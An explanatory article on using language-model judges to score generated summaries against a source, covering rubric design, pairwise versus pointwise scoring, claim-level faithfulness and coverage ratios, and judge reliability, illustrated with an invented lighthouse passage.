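# Using language models to score generated text against a source: rubrics, partial credit and accidental merit

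## What a language-model judge does when it grades a text

An LLM judge, or autograder, is a large language model that grades a text under written instructions. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of writing to produce text in response to other text, called a prompt. To make the model a judge, someone writes a prompt containing the text to grade, the grading standards and the form the answer should take. The model needs no further training for this, so the same one can grade both news summaries and essays.

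Researchers and companies use LLM judges mostly to grade writing that has no answer key. A short program can check a sum or test whether a piece of code works, but it can't tell whether a summary is good, and the people who can are slow and expensive. Many of these tasks start from a source, the text that an output (the generated text being graded) should summarise, retell or draw on. The judge is given both texts and grades how well the output represents the source.

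An invented case makes this easier to follow. The source is four sentences long:

> "The lighthouse at Carrow Point was automated in 1988. Its last keeper, Ines Vale, moved to the village and repaired clocks. When a storm cut the power in 2003, she climbed the tower and turned the lamp by hand until dawn. The village later named its harbour road after her."

Anyone who wants to grade summaries of this passage must first decide which facts matter. Suppose they pick four:

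- K1: the automation of the lighthouse in 1988
- K2: the last keeper's work repairing clocks
- K3: the lamp that she turned by hand in 2003
- K4: the road that bears her name

Two systems then write summaries.

> Output A: "The lighthouse was automated in 1988. Its last keeper, Ines Vale, repaired clocks, and in a 2003 storm she turned the lamp by hand until midnight."

> Output B: "The lighthouse was automated in 1988. A storm cut the power in 2003 and Ines Vale turned the lamp by hand."

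Output A conveys K1, K2 and K3, but "midnight" is wrong because Vale kept going until dawn. Output B conveys only K1 and K3, and everything in it is true. Which summary is better depends on how much a false detail lowers the score compared with a missing fact. The person who sets up the grading has to decide this, because it can't be determined from the source.

### From source to total

They settle it in the rubric, which consists of the written criteria, the score levels and the rules for combining points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement and says that a rubric's criteria should be explicit and that a grader should be able to check each one independently and get the same result again. A rubric may call for one overall mark, a mark on each of several scales, or a list of yes-or-no answers. For the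 lighthouse, the simplest version gives one point for each of K1 to K4.

Next, the judge prompt puts everything into a single text. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and much-copied design that follows the usual order. The prompt begins with the task (rate one summary of a news article) and a definition of the quality to rate, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. It then lists a few steps, which the model has written in advance from the task and the definition: read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score. The article, the summary and a blank form for the score come last.

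What comes back is the verdict. It may be a number, a label such as "met" or "not met", or a preference for one text over another. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, list two further things that a judge can return with it, an explanation of the result and suggestions for improving the text. The number needs some care. Liu and colleagues noticed that models favour one digit, often 3 on a five-point scale, and return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so that many outputs tie. Their remedy was to take the probability that the model assigns to each possible score and compute the average:

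score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If a model gives a score of 3 a probability of 60% and a score of 4 a probability of 40%, the final score is 3.4. The probabilities were not available for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that performed best in the tests, so the researchers ran it twenty times on each summary and estimated them from the answers.

When there are several criteria, the verdicts must also be combined into a total. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a current version of the whole pipeline in *Autorubric*. Their open-source software sends the judge a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdicts on the others. The judge answers each request with "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and a sentence or two of reasons. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, then multiplies each verdict by the weight of its criterion, adds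 up the results and divides by the largest possible sum.

On the four-fact rubric, a judge that makes no mistakes gives Output A three of four points, or 0.75, and Output B 0.5. The wrong "midnight" doesn't lower Output A's score, because no criterion mentions errors. If the grader adds a criterion that subtracts one point for contradicting the source, Output A drops to 0.5 and the two summaries tie, though neither has changed. A total therefore reflects the choices in the rubric as well as the quality of the writing, and nobody can interpret 0.75 without knowing those choices.

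People tend to trust a judge's stated reasons too much as a record of how it reached its verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanations are rationalisations after the fact and no replacement for a human reviewer.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

So far the judge has graded one output at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the LLM-as-a-judge technique, describes drawbacks of both methods. Single scores can miss small differences between outputs, and they may shift when the judge model changes. With pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten outputs to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scoring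 is more common in healthcare, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found it in 42 of 49 studies and pairwise comparison in 7.

Scoring outputs separately and comparing them directly often give different results. Li, Dong and colleagues point out that a judge can give one output a 5 and another a 4 and still fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

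Comparing two answers also seems to make judges easier to sway with style and more likely to pick a winner when the answers are equal or nearly so. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and in 9% under single scoring. A second test used pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, the only thing the judge had to assess. Single scoring correctly gave equal marks to between 85% and 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, saw something similar in a small study of two older OpenAI models, which kept picking winners between answers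 whose average scores differed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

When a judge gives two texts the same score, they may be equally good, or the judge's scale may be too coarse to separate them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, and two answers to the same question received identical scores 67% of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking the same model directly which answer was better recovered real differences that the scores had hidden. There is therefore a good case for using a capable judge to compare two decent candidates directly, but comparison is the wrong method for deciding whether a summary earned its marks, because it produces a winner even when both summaries are worthless.

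### What the judge checks the output against

A judge can grade an output against its source, against a reference answer that somebody considers good, or using only its own sense of quality. The usual terms don't separate the first method from the third. "Reference-based" grading means that the judge has a reference answer, and Li, Dong and colleagues call everything else "reference-free", including comparison with the source.

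These differences matter a lot in the lighthouse example. With the source in the prompt, a judge can catch the error "midnight". Suppose it has only a model answer instead: "Ines Vale, last keeper of a lighthouse automated in 1988, turned its lamp by hand in a 2003 storm." That sentence is accurate, but it doesn't say when she stopped, so the judge can't use it to catch the error. It also omits the clocks, so a strict judge might mark Output A down for mentioning them, even though the detail is true. With neither text, the judge can rate the fluency of the two outputs, which are both fluent, but can't check their facts against the source.

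A reference answer helps a judge even when it could solve the problem alone. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including some on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, failures fell to 6, though it still often copied the mistake from the answers it was grading. When the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate request and then gave it that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3. The judge's knowledge was the same throughout, so the extra failures without a reference came from the influence of the answers it was grading.

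### How judges took over from counting words

Before 2023, most automatic grading of generated text counted words. The standard measures were BLEU (2002), used mainly for translation, and ROUGE (2004), used for summaries. Both compare an output with a human-written reference text. Roughly, BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short phrases appear in the reference, and ROUGE measures how many of the reference's appear in the output.

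Scoring a text by the words it shares with a reference can favor a false statement over a true one. Suppose the reference is "turned the lamp by hand until dawn". The false version "turned the lamp by hand until midnight" shares six of its seven words, while the true paraphrase "kept the light going manually all night" shares only "the". Someone also has to write references for every new task, which costs money.

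Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings on a standard collection of news summaries, which people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that a measure ranks the summaries exactly as people do and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Three versions of ROUGE, which counts matching words, averaged between 0.17 and 0.21. G-Eval running on GPT-4 reached 0.51, which is much higher but still a long way from 1. A smaller model trained specifically for evaluation had already reached 0.47. A language-model judge is more convenient than these older evaluators because it needs a prompt rather than training data.

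The result that most improved the reputation of LLM judges came from Zheng and colleagues in the same year. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. However, these votes were preferences between chat replies, and a judge that shares those preferences can still miss a factual error in a summary, such as a wrong hour.

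In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Around 95% of the papers still report some automatic metric. BLEU and ROUGE, the older metrics based on word counts, remain in use, usually alongside newer measures. More worryingly, only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against human ratings.

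Developers now use judges to give feedback to models during training and to label data for later use, as well as to produce published results. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe these uses in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* and argue that enthusiasm for judges has outpaced scrutiny of them. Judges are also used in medicine, where an error such as "midnight" for "dawn" can matter more. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies up to February 2026, with judges grading clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning, answers to medical questions and summaries of radiology reports.

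### Reliability and validity

The value of a judge's scores depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how far scores stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how far they measure the quality they are meant to measure. A judge that gives every text a 5 is perfectly reliable, since changes in wording or layout never affect its scores, but it is useless because those scores can't distinguish a good text from a bad one.

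Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity by the type of error. A judge lacks reliability when its errors are random, so that the same procedure gives different results on different runs, and lacks validity when its errors are systematic, so that the results are consistently wrong in one direction. Averaging many runs of a judge reduces random error but not systematic error. Judges do make random errors. When Yagubyan repeated each comparison fifty times, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority.

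Most tests of LLM judges check whether verdicts change when they shouldn't, so a judge that always gives 5 would pass. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether verdicts change when they should. Seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims, such as a change of register, left the correct verdict the same. Others changed it, for instance by removing a "may" or by widening a finding from one river basin to all of them. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the judges set to stay steady on at least 90% of the harmless edits, their verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of those and changed on only 31.9% of the edits that called for a different verdict.

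In the lighthouse example, an equivalent judge would correctly give the same faithfulness score to a summary with "repaired clocks" as to one with "mended clocks", but would wrongly give the same score whether the summary said Vale worked until dawn or until midnight. Overclaiming in science is hard to detect, and judges may well do better on plain facts. But the experiment does show that consistent scores are not evidence that a judge detects changes in meaning.

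### A third output

One more summary of the lighthouse passage remains to grade.

> Output C: "Salt gears dream the wick. Dawn is a hand of unpaid clocks. The road swallows its keeper's volt."

The sentences are grammatical, but they don't mention automation, the storm or Ines Vale, and a reader who had never seen the source could not recover any of K1 to K4 from them. Yet the vocabulary is suspiciously close to the source's. If "keeper's" counts as "keeper", nine of the output's eighteen words occur in the source, including "dawn", "hand", "clocks" and "road".

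An LLM judge grading Output C has the source in the same prompt, so it can connect Output C's unpaid clocks with Vale's repair work, the hand and the dawn with the night of the storm, and the road that swallows its keeper with the road that took her name. If it accepts those readings as K2, K3 and K4, Output C earns 0.75, the same as Output A and more than the short, accurate Output B.

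## Checking an output against its source

Output C can reach 0.75 because the judge compares a whole text with a whole source and may connect any part of one with any part of the other. Researchers who want a more exact score replace that single open comparison with many small ones:

1. Split the output into single claims.
2. Test each claim against the source and label it supported, contradicted or absent.
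3. List the source's key facts.
4. Test whether the output conveys each key fact.
5. Compute the ratios.

The first two steps measure faithfulness, the share of the output's claims that the source supports. The next two measure coverage, the share of the key facts that the output conveys. An evaluation needs both, since a system can avoid every error by writing almost nothing. Omissions may also be more common than errors. *ARC* (2025), which examined summaries of long documents including legal opinions, found that every model left out important facts more often than it got them wrong.

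### Claims and verdicts

Output A divides into four claims:

- The lighthouse was automated in 1988 (supported).
- Its last keeper, Ines Vale, repaired clocks (supported).
- Ines Vale turned the lamp by hand in a 2003 storm (supported).
- Ines Vale kept turning it until midnight (contradicted).

A language model usually splits the text into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for the split: one assertion per claim, nothing lost from the sentence, every name kept, and no near-duplicate claims. Models are good at this. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that a reader couldn't understand out of context. The model had also missed three claims.

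A judge needs the source to check an output's claims. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the source matters. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, although their prices differed by a factor of ten or more. In one case, an assistant read three passages about house extensions and replied that it couldn't work out the cost from them. A judge that saw only this careful reply found no fault in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed to the one that gave a price per square foot.

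Giving a judge more material doesn't always help. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct reference summary along with a news article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. The judge may have marked true details as errors because the summary omitted them.

Claims that contradict the source and claims absent from it both lower faithfulness, but recording them separately is useful because an absent claim may be true. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) worked with BBC articles and their published summaries in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*. They cite a manual review in which 37% of the English summaries contained something that a reader could not infer from the article, often because the journalist had added background knowledge. Such background can pass the evaluation in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which tests truth rather than faithfulness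 because it accepts evidence from web pages as well as from the source.

### The three ratios

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, set out formulas that several later studies have adapted:

faithfulness = sentences with no factual error ÷ all sentences in the output

coverage = key facts that the output conveys ÷ all key facts on the list

conciseness = sentences that convey at least one key fact ÷ all sentences in the output

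"Completeness" here means coverage. A key fact is a short sentence with one piece of information and at most two or three entities, such as people or places. People write the list of key facts by default, but a model can draft it when no human list exists.

Their faithfulness formula counts sentences. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, count claims instead, dividing the supported claims by all claims, and keep the other two formulas. With their version, the lighthouse summaries score as follows:

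| Output | Claims supported | Faithfulness | Key facts conveyed | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 of 0 | undefined | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The error about midnight, which the simple four-fact rubric missed, now lowers Output A's faithfulness.

Conciseness here measures the density of listed facts, not length. If Output B gained a third sentence, "Ines Vale moved to the village", its faithfulness would stay at 1.0, but its conciseness would fall to 0.67 because that fact isn't on the list. Short summaries can therefore score poorly. Zhou and colleagues also scored the human-written summaries that came with their conversations, many of them only two or three sentences long. These scored 65% for conciseness and 39% for coverage, while the weakest model in the study scored 70% and 43%.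 A two-sentence summary of a long meeting can't convey twenty facts, so the low coverage reflects the assignment at least as much as the writers.

### How well judges apply them

Song and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4 on news summaries that people had annotated. The method classified single sentences with a balanced accuracy of 86%. But its faithfulness scores for whole summaries correlated with human scores no better than those from G-Eval, the prompt that asks for one rating from 1 to 5 (0.83 against 0.84).

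The gain was in coverage, where the correlation with human scores rose from 0.31 for G-Eval to 0.69 for the new method. Much of this came from the list of key facts. G-Eval reached 0.55 when the researchers gave it the same list, but only 0.30 when they told it to rate completeness without one. In one news summary, a human found eight of the ten key facts and the new method found seven, while G-Eval gave the summary 2 out of 5.

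Matching key facts is easier than checking support, for people as well as models. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had three annotators do both tasks in English and Chinese. Their agreement was 0.79 for key facts and 0.58 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern, with 0.86 and 0.63. One would expect this, since matching compares a short fact with a short summary, while checking support means searching a long source.

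The best judge that Zhou and colleagues tried for support checking, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, up from 0.77 for GPT-4o, the earlier standard. It marked around 95% of all claims as supported, so it can't have wrongly rejected many. Together, these figures suggest that it accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims. Faithfulness scores in the high nineties are therefore probably slightly inflated.

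### An output with no claims

Output C has no checkable claims. "Dawn is a hand of unpaid clocks" is neither true nor false of anything at Carrow Point. The output's faithfulness is therefore 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

The instructions for splitting text into claims determine whether software reports zero claims. Zhou and colleagues tell their model to lose nothing from the text, and a model that does so may turn the sentence into "Dawn is a hand". The source doesn't support that claim, so faithfulness would be 0. Some methods in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* extract only claims that a judge could verify, which would leave nothing to count. The sentence-based formula avoids a zero denominator because Output C has three sentences, but it relies on the judge not marking them "no error".

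The evaluator has to decide how to score outputs that make no claims. Suppose a system writes ten outputs, of which five are accurate and five, like Output C, make no claims. If outputs without claims score 0, the system's average faithfulness is 0.5. If they score 1 because they contain no false claims, or if the evaluator drops them, the average is 1.0. Choosing the rule after seeing the results can change which system wins, so the evaluator needs to fix it beforehand. A sensible rule is to record "no claims" as a separate outcome and report how often it occurs, along with the coverage, which is 0 for Output C.

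A bad scoring rule can be hard to notice. Gilhuly and Shahzad have a model write yes-or-no questions about a summary and answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Matching answers count as consistent, even when both are "unknown". If the model answers "unknown" both times to every question about Output C, which is nonsense, Output C gets a perfect consistency score.

### Hiding the source during the coverage step

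The judge needs the source to check support, but hiding the source is safer when the judge checks coverage, because the judge then has to rely on the output's own words. A judge that has just read about Vale's repair work can find it in the phrase "unpaid clocks", even though Output C never mentions repairs.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, calls this kind of mistake a "gap-filling bias". In its example, a model drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. The paper suggests that they supplied the missing rule from the context or from their own expectations. This is one worked example about logic, so it supports the point about summaries only by analogy, but in both cases the judge's prompt contains the missing piece and the graded text does not.

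The two tasks can be split into separate model calls with no shared history. In one call, the model receives the output and the key facts, and identifies which facts the output conveys. In the other, it receives the output's claims and the source, and identifies which claims the source supports. Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both divide the work this way.

The key-fact list still reveals part of the source. A judge that reads "the last keeper's work repairing clocks" can connect it with "unpaid clocks" even if it has never seen the passage. Questions reveal less. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write questions about the source and then answer them from the summary alone. The prompt forbids inference and requires the model to return "UNANSWERABLE" when the information is missing. Coverage is the share of questions the model can answer. A model given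 only Output C should find no answer when asked what work the last keeper did in the village.

This score counts answers without checking that they are right. If the model is asked how long Vale turned the lamp, it can answer "until midnight" from Output A, and the question counts as covered. Nguyen and colleagues check for wrong facts with a separate consistency score. An evaluator who wants to count only correct answers also has to compare each one with the source's answer.

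Hiding the source adds little to the cost. The source is usually the longest text, and the judge reads it once per output in either design. The extra request contains only a summary and a short list, and the same list can be used for every output made from that source. Zhou and colleagues spent about $2,300 on model use for 50,400 summaries and 1.1 million claims, or under five cents per summary, including the cost of writing the summaries. Paying people to settle the key facts costs more.

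### Claims split too finely or too coarsely

Output A's faithfulness score depends on how the splitter divides it into claims. Treating each sentence as one claim gives 1 of 2, or 0.5. If the lamp and midnight form one claim, the score is 2 of 3, or 0.67. The four-claim split gives 0.75, and making "Ines Vale was the last keeper" a separate claim raises it to 0.8. Scores are comparable only when the same method splits every output.

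Very fine splitting also makes serious errors look small. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, their model split a summary of a doctor's appointment into 56 claims, including separate claims that the patient had no vaccines that day and that he had no shots. If one of the 56 claims were false, faithfulness would still be 0.98, even if that claim were the diagnosis. *Evaluate Summarization in Fine-Granularity* (Yuan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) adds a second pass that merges fragments such as a date standing alone.

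Splitting a sentence into separate statements can also delete an error. "Vale turned the lamp by hand because the lighthouse was automated" breaks into two true statements, and the false "because" disappears. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which deals with reports that combine text and tables, instructs its splitter to watch for links such as "as a result" and lets it keep a comparison that needs several values in one statement.

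Under a stricter rule, an output is faithful only if every part of it is, so Output A would score 0. Many benchmarks define faithfulness this way. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human annotators follow this definition. They had five models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with human verdicts on whole summaries. In two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts were closer to the average of the sentence scores than to the strict rule for all five models, and in the other two this held for three of the five. They then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences they reviewed, 61 were wrong. Human labels are a weak standard for single errors like "midnight", because people tend to pass a mostly accurate summary.

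### Paraphrase and inference

A judge has to accept paraphrases of a fact, but evaluators disagree about how loose a paraphrase can be. Suppose a summary says that Vale "worked through the night". The source says she turned the lamp until dawn, but not when the power failed. Zhou and colleagues accept whatever a judge can infer from the text, so the claim would probably pass, whereas the no-inference rule in *LongSumEval* might exclude it. In coverage checks, the risk is giving credit for vague statements. The prompt in *OmniMemBench* (2026), a test of memory over long dialogues, tells the judge to accept different phrasing but give no credit for partial or vague mentions. Under that rule, "someone helped at the lighthouse in 2003" would not earn credit for K3.

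Kumar and colleagues also tried a stricter checker, a small entailment model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. On answers that stayed close to their source, it found as many errors as an LLM judge and raised fewer false alarms. But on summaries, which reword their source, its balanced accuracy was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

### Disagreement over key facts

Coverage depends on which facts someone chose to list. A grader who cares most about the electricity might replace K2 and K4 with one fact, that the storm cut the power. Output B would then cover all three facts and Output A only two, so the ranking would reverse.

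Zhou and colleagues had a model propose key facts and then reconsider them. Human experts reviewed the 4,759 facts the model had withdrawn and restored 1,659. The experts agreed on which of these doubtful cases were key at a level of 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance. Machine-made lists also made scoring somewhat less accurate. In tests by Song and colleagues, the correlation with human coverage scores fell from 0.69 to 0.57 when a model wrote the list.

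Some of the disagreement comes from readers wanting different things. Min and colleagues drew up categories of important information for each field, such as decisions for meetings and treatments for medical papers. Two experts preferred the resulting lists to general ones 75% of the time. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) generates a list for each reader based on their role and needs. A list that suits one purpose can be poor for another, so a coverage score should always be reported with its list.

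### Long sources

A short list of questions covers less of a long source. Nguyen and colleagues worked with documents of 400 to 27,000 words, yet they prompted for only 6 to 12 questions per document. A summary of one of the longest documents could answer every question and still omit a great deal.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder when the evidence is surrounded by irrelevant text. Kumar and colleagues found that placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents made judges miss more errors, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Their remedy is to show the judge only the parts of the source most closely related to the claims, and 11% of the source was enough to find 98% of the errors that the judge found with the whole source. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) does something similar for book-length texts,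 checking each summary against the passage that the question came from. This works when the evidence is in one place, but a selection of passages may miss the sentence that disproves a claim such as "Vale never went back to the tower", because that sentence could be anywhere in the book.

### Figurative retellings

The procedure assumes that an output means what it literally says. Consider a retelling that does not:

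> "In the storm of 2003 the dead lamp borrowed Ines Vale's arms and kept turning until the sun came up."

This is literally false because lamps can't borrow arms. If a splitter keeps the wording, it produces a claim that the source doesn't support, which lowers the faithfulness score. A splitter that first rewrites the metaphor as "Ines Vale turned the lamp by hand until dawn" produces a true claim, but with that much freedom it might also rewrite Output C as something true.

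The coverage step is the better guide here, provided the judge can't see the source. A reader who knows nothing about Carrow Point can tell from the retelling that Vale turned the lamp by hand during a storm in 2003, so the retelling conveys K3. The same reader would learn nothing about her from "Dawn is a hand of unpaid clocks".

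## Writing the rubric

A list of key facts is a simple rubric, but people who commission a retelling usually want more than facts, so rubrics often include a line like "captures the essence of the source". A judge can defend almost any verdict on that line. The judge could pass Output A because it has the keeper and her night at the lamp, or fail it because it leaves out the village's thanks. Even Output C could pass if the judge decides that the passage is essentially about time, labour and neglect.

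To make the criterion checkable, its author has to decide what the essence is. One reasonable reading is that automation replaced the keeper, the power failed, she came back, and the village remembered. Four items follow from this, and a fifth covers errors:

| Item | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the lighthouse became automatic | met | met | not met |
| States that its former keeper turned the lamp by hand | met | not met | not met |
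| States that a power cut made this necessary | not met | met | not met |
| States that the village named a road after her | not met | not met | not met |
| Contradicts nothing in the source | not met | met | met |

Output B fails the second item because it never identifies Ines Vale as the keeper, an omission the four-fact rubric did not catch. Someone else might choose different items, but that disagreement, which the vague wording hid, is now visible.

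The last item is flawed, since Output C earns its only point there by making no claims. Deducting points for a fault works better than awarding them for its absence.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of rubric-based judging, gave its annotators rules that also suit this job. A rubric has two to ten yes-or-no items, each with exactly one requirement, and the annotators write them before seeing any answer. If the second and third items above were combined, Outputs A and B would each meet half of the new item, and the judge would have to improvise a score. Someone who had read Output A before writing the rubric might add an item about clock repairs because Output A mentions them.

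In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues warn that listing what a judge should attend to also permits it to ignore everything else. The checkable items in the table, for example, give a retelling no credit for noticing the irony that the automatic light needed its keeper.

### One score or separate criteria

Chen and colleagues call a rubric holistic if it produces one overall mark, analytic if it produces a separate mark for each of several dimensions, and atomic if it produces yes-or-no verdicts like those in the table.

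Separate verdicts show what went wrong. They also let an evaluator find out which criteria a judge applies unreliably, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out.

It is less clear that they make the total more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five designs on four tasks that experts had already scored. The table gives the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. Each range covers five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

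| Task | Whole rubric, one request | Model splits rubric into weighted sub-criteria | One request per listed item | Model rewrites rubric in more detail | Software tunes the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.12–0.14 | 0.14–0.18 | – | 0.13–0.15 | 0.14–0.33 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.10–0.15 | 0.20–0.39 | – | 0.44–0.52 | 0.12–0.47 |
| Biology answers | 0.12–0.26 | – | 0.14–0.16 | 0.13–0.26 | 0.12–0.28 |
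| Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | 0.04–0.11 | – | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.21 | 0.19–0.20 |

The plainest design was the best or close to it almost everywhere. But the report's headline figure, a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares a stronger judge model with weaker ones using that design's single rubric, so it measures the benefit of a better model rather than a better design.

The poor results for sub-criteria are evidence against rubrics that software has split and tuned, but only weak evidence about criteria that a person has thought through. A model produced the sub-criteria, and an optimiser set their weights to fit 85 answers that other models had written and scored. The experts had given each essay one overall mark, so a judge that gave one overall mark was doing the same task. None of the five judges was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length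 before answering.

Some kinds of quality may be hard to split into separate rubric items. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal writing in which rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the known quality ranking, while direct comparison of two texts correlated at 0.91. Separate items are still the obvious choice for checking which facts a summary conveys. A clear rubric in one prompt takes little compute and is hard to beat for matching an overall mark.

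### Yes-or-no items, graded levels and anchors

A yes-or-no item suits a requirement that an output either meets or doesn't. Clarity comes in degrees, so a graded scale keeps information that a yes-or-no item would lose, though a judge may not be able to tell every grade apart.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a mixture of criteria on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, the model matched the reference verdict 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose exactly the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. It tended to pick levels near the ends of the scale.

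These numbers suggest that a difference of one level on a graded scale means very little for a single output. They don't prove that yes-or-no items are more reliable. Guessing gets a yes-or-no item right half the time and a five-level item a fifth of the time, and the experiment had only one yes-or-no criterion, as the researchers caution. The reference verdicts also came from a language model.

A scale can consist of bare numbers or come with anchors, which describe what earns each level. Without them, every judge has to invent its own meaning for "3 out of 5". For Vale's night at the lamp, a three-level scale might have these anchors:

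- 2: states that the keeper turned the lamp by hand
- 1: states that somebody kept the light going, but not who or how
- 0: mentions a lamp, a hand or a night without stating that anybody did anything

It helps to write the lowest anchor with the most tempting failure in mind, which here is Output C. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend anchors, following long practice in education, but their experiments don't compare scales with and without them. Adding more description to a rubric can make scoring worse. In the RAND tests, when a model expanded the rubric, essay scores stayed about as accurate as before, but errors on replies to harmful requests became three to five times as large.

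### General criteria or criteria for one source

The criterion "conveys the main facts" could be used for any source, but "states that a power cut made this necessary" works only for Carrow Point. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A general criterion might require an answer to contain all relevant clinical facts, so the judge has to know what they are. If a specific criterion instead requires the right dose of acetaminophen for a 50 kg patient, the judge only has to look for that dose.

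General criteria have a theoretical limit. Chen and colleagues report a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that its scores don't correlate with. The practical limit on specific criteria is the labour of writing them. One benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch used, in which AI systems write research reports, needed 931 expert criteria for 65 questions.

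Even specific criteria leave room for interpretation. On that benchmark, the judges Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash ranked three systems in the same order but gave different verdicts on 21.5% of the criteria. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis and on 14% to 15% of those that called for a list or for depth. One system scored 0.62 with one judge and 0.77 with the other.

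### One request or many

A judge can mark all the criteria in one reply. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge receives two answers and the whole list of criteria, and returns a pass or fail for each answer on every criterion. Autorubric, the software by Rao and Callison-Burch, instead sends a separate request for each criterion. With three judges and ten criteria, scoring one output takes thirty requests, each of which has to include the output.

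The separation could matter for a text like Output C, because a judge that has just accepted "unpaid clocks" as clock repair may be more likely to accept the swallowed keeper as the road that took her name. Whether the extra requests help seems to depend on the model. The biology questions in the RAND study had lists of 1 to 22 items. Judging the items one at a time cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.26 to 0.16 and helped both mini models slightly, but the two larger models did slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble tracking several criteria at once.

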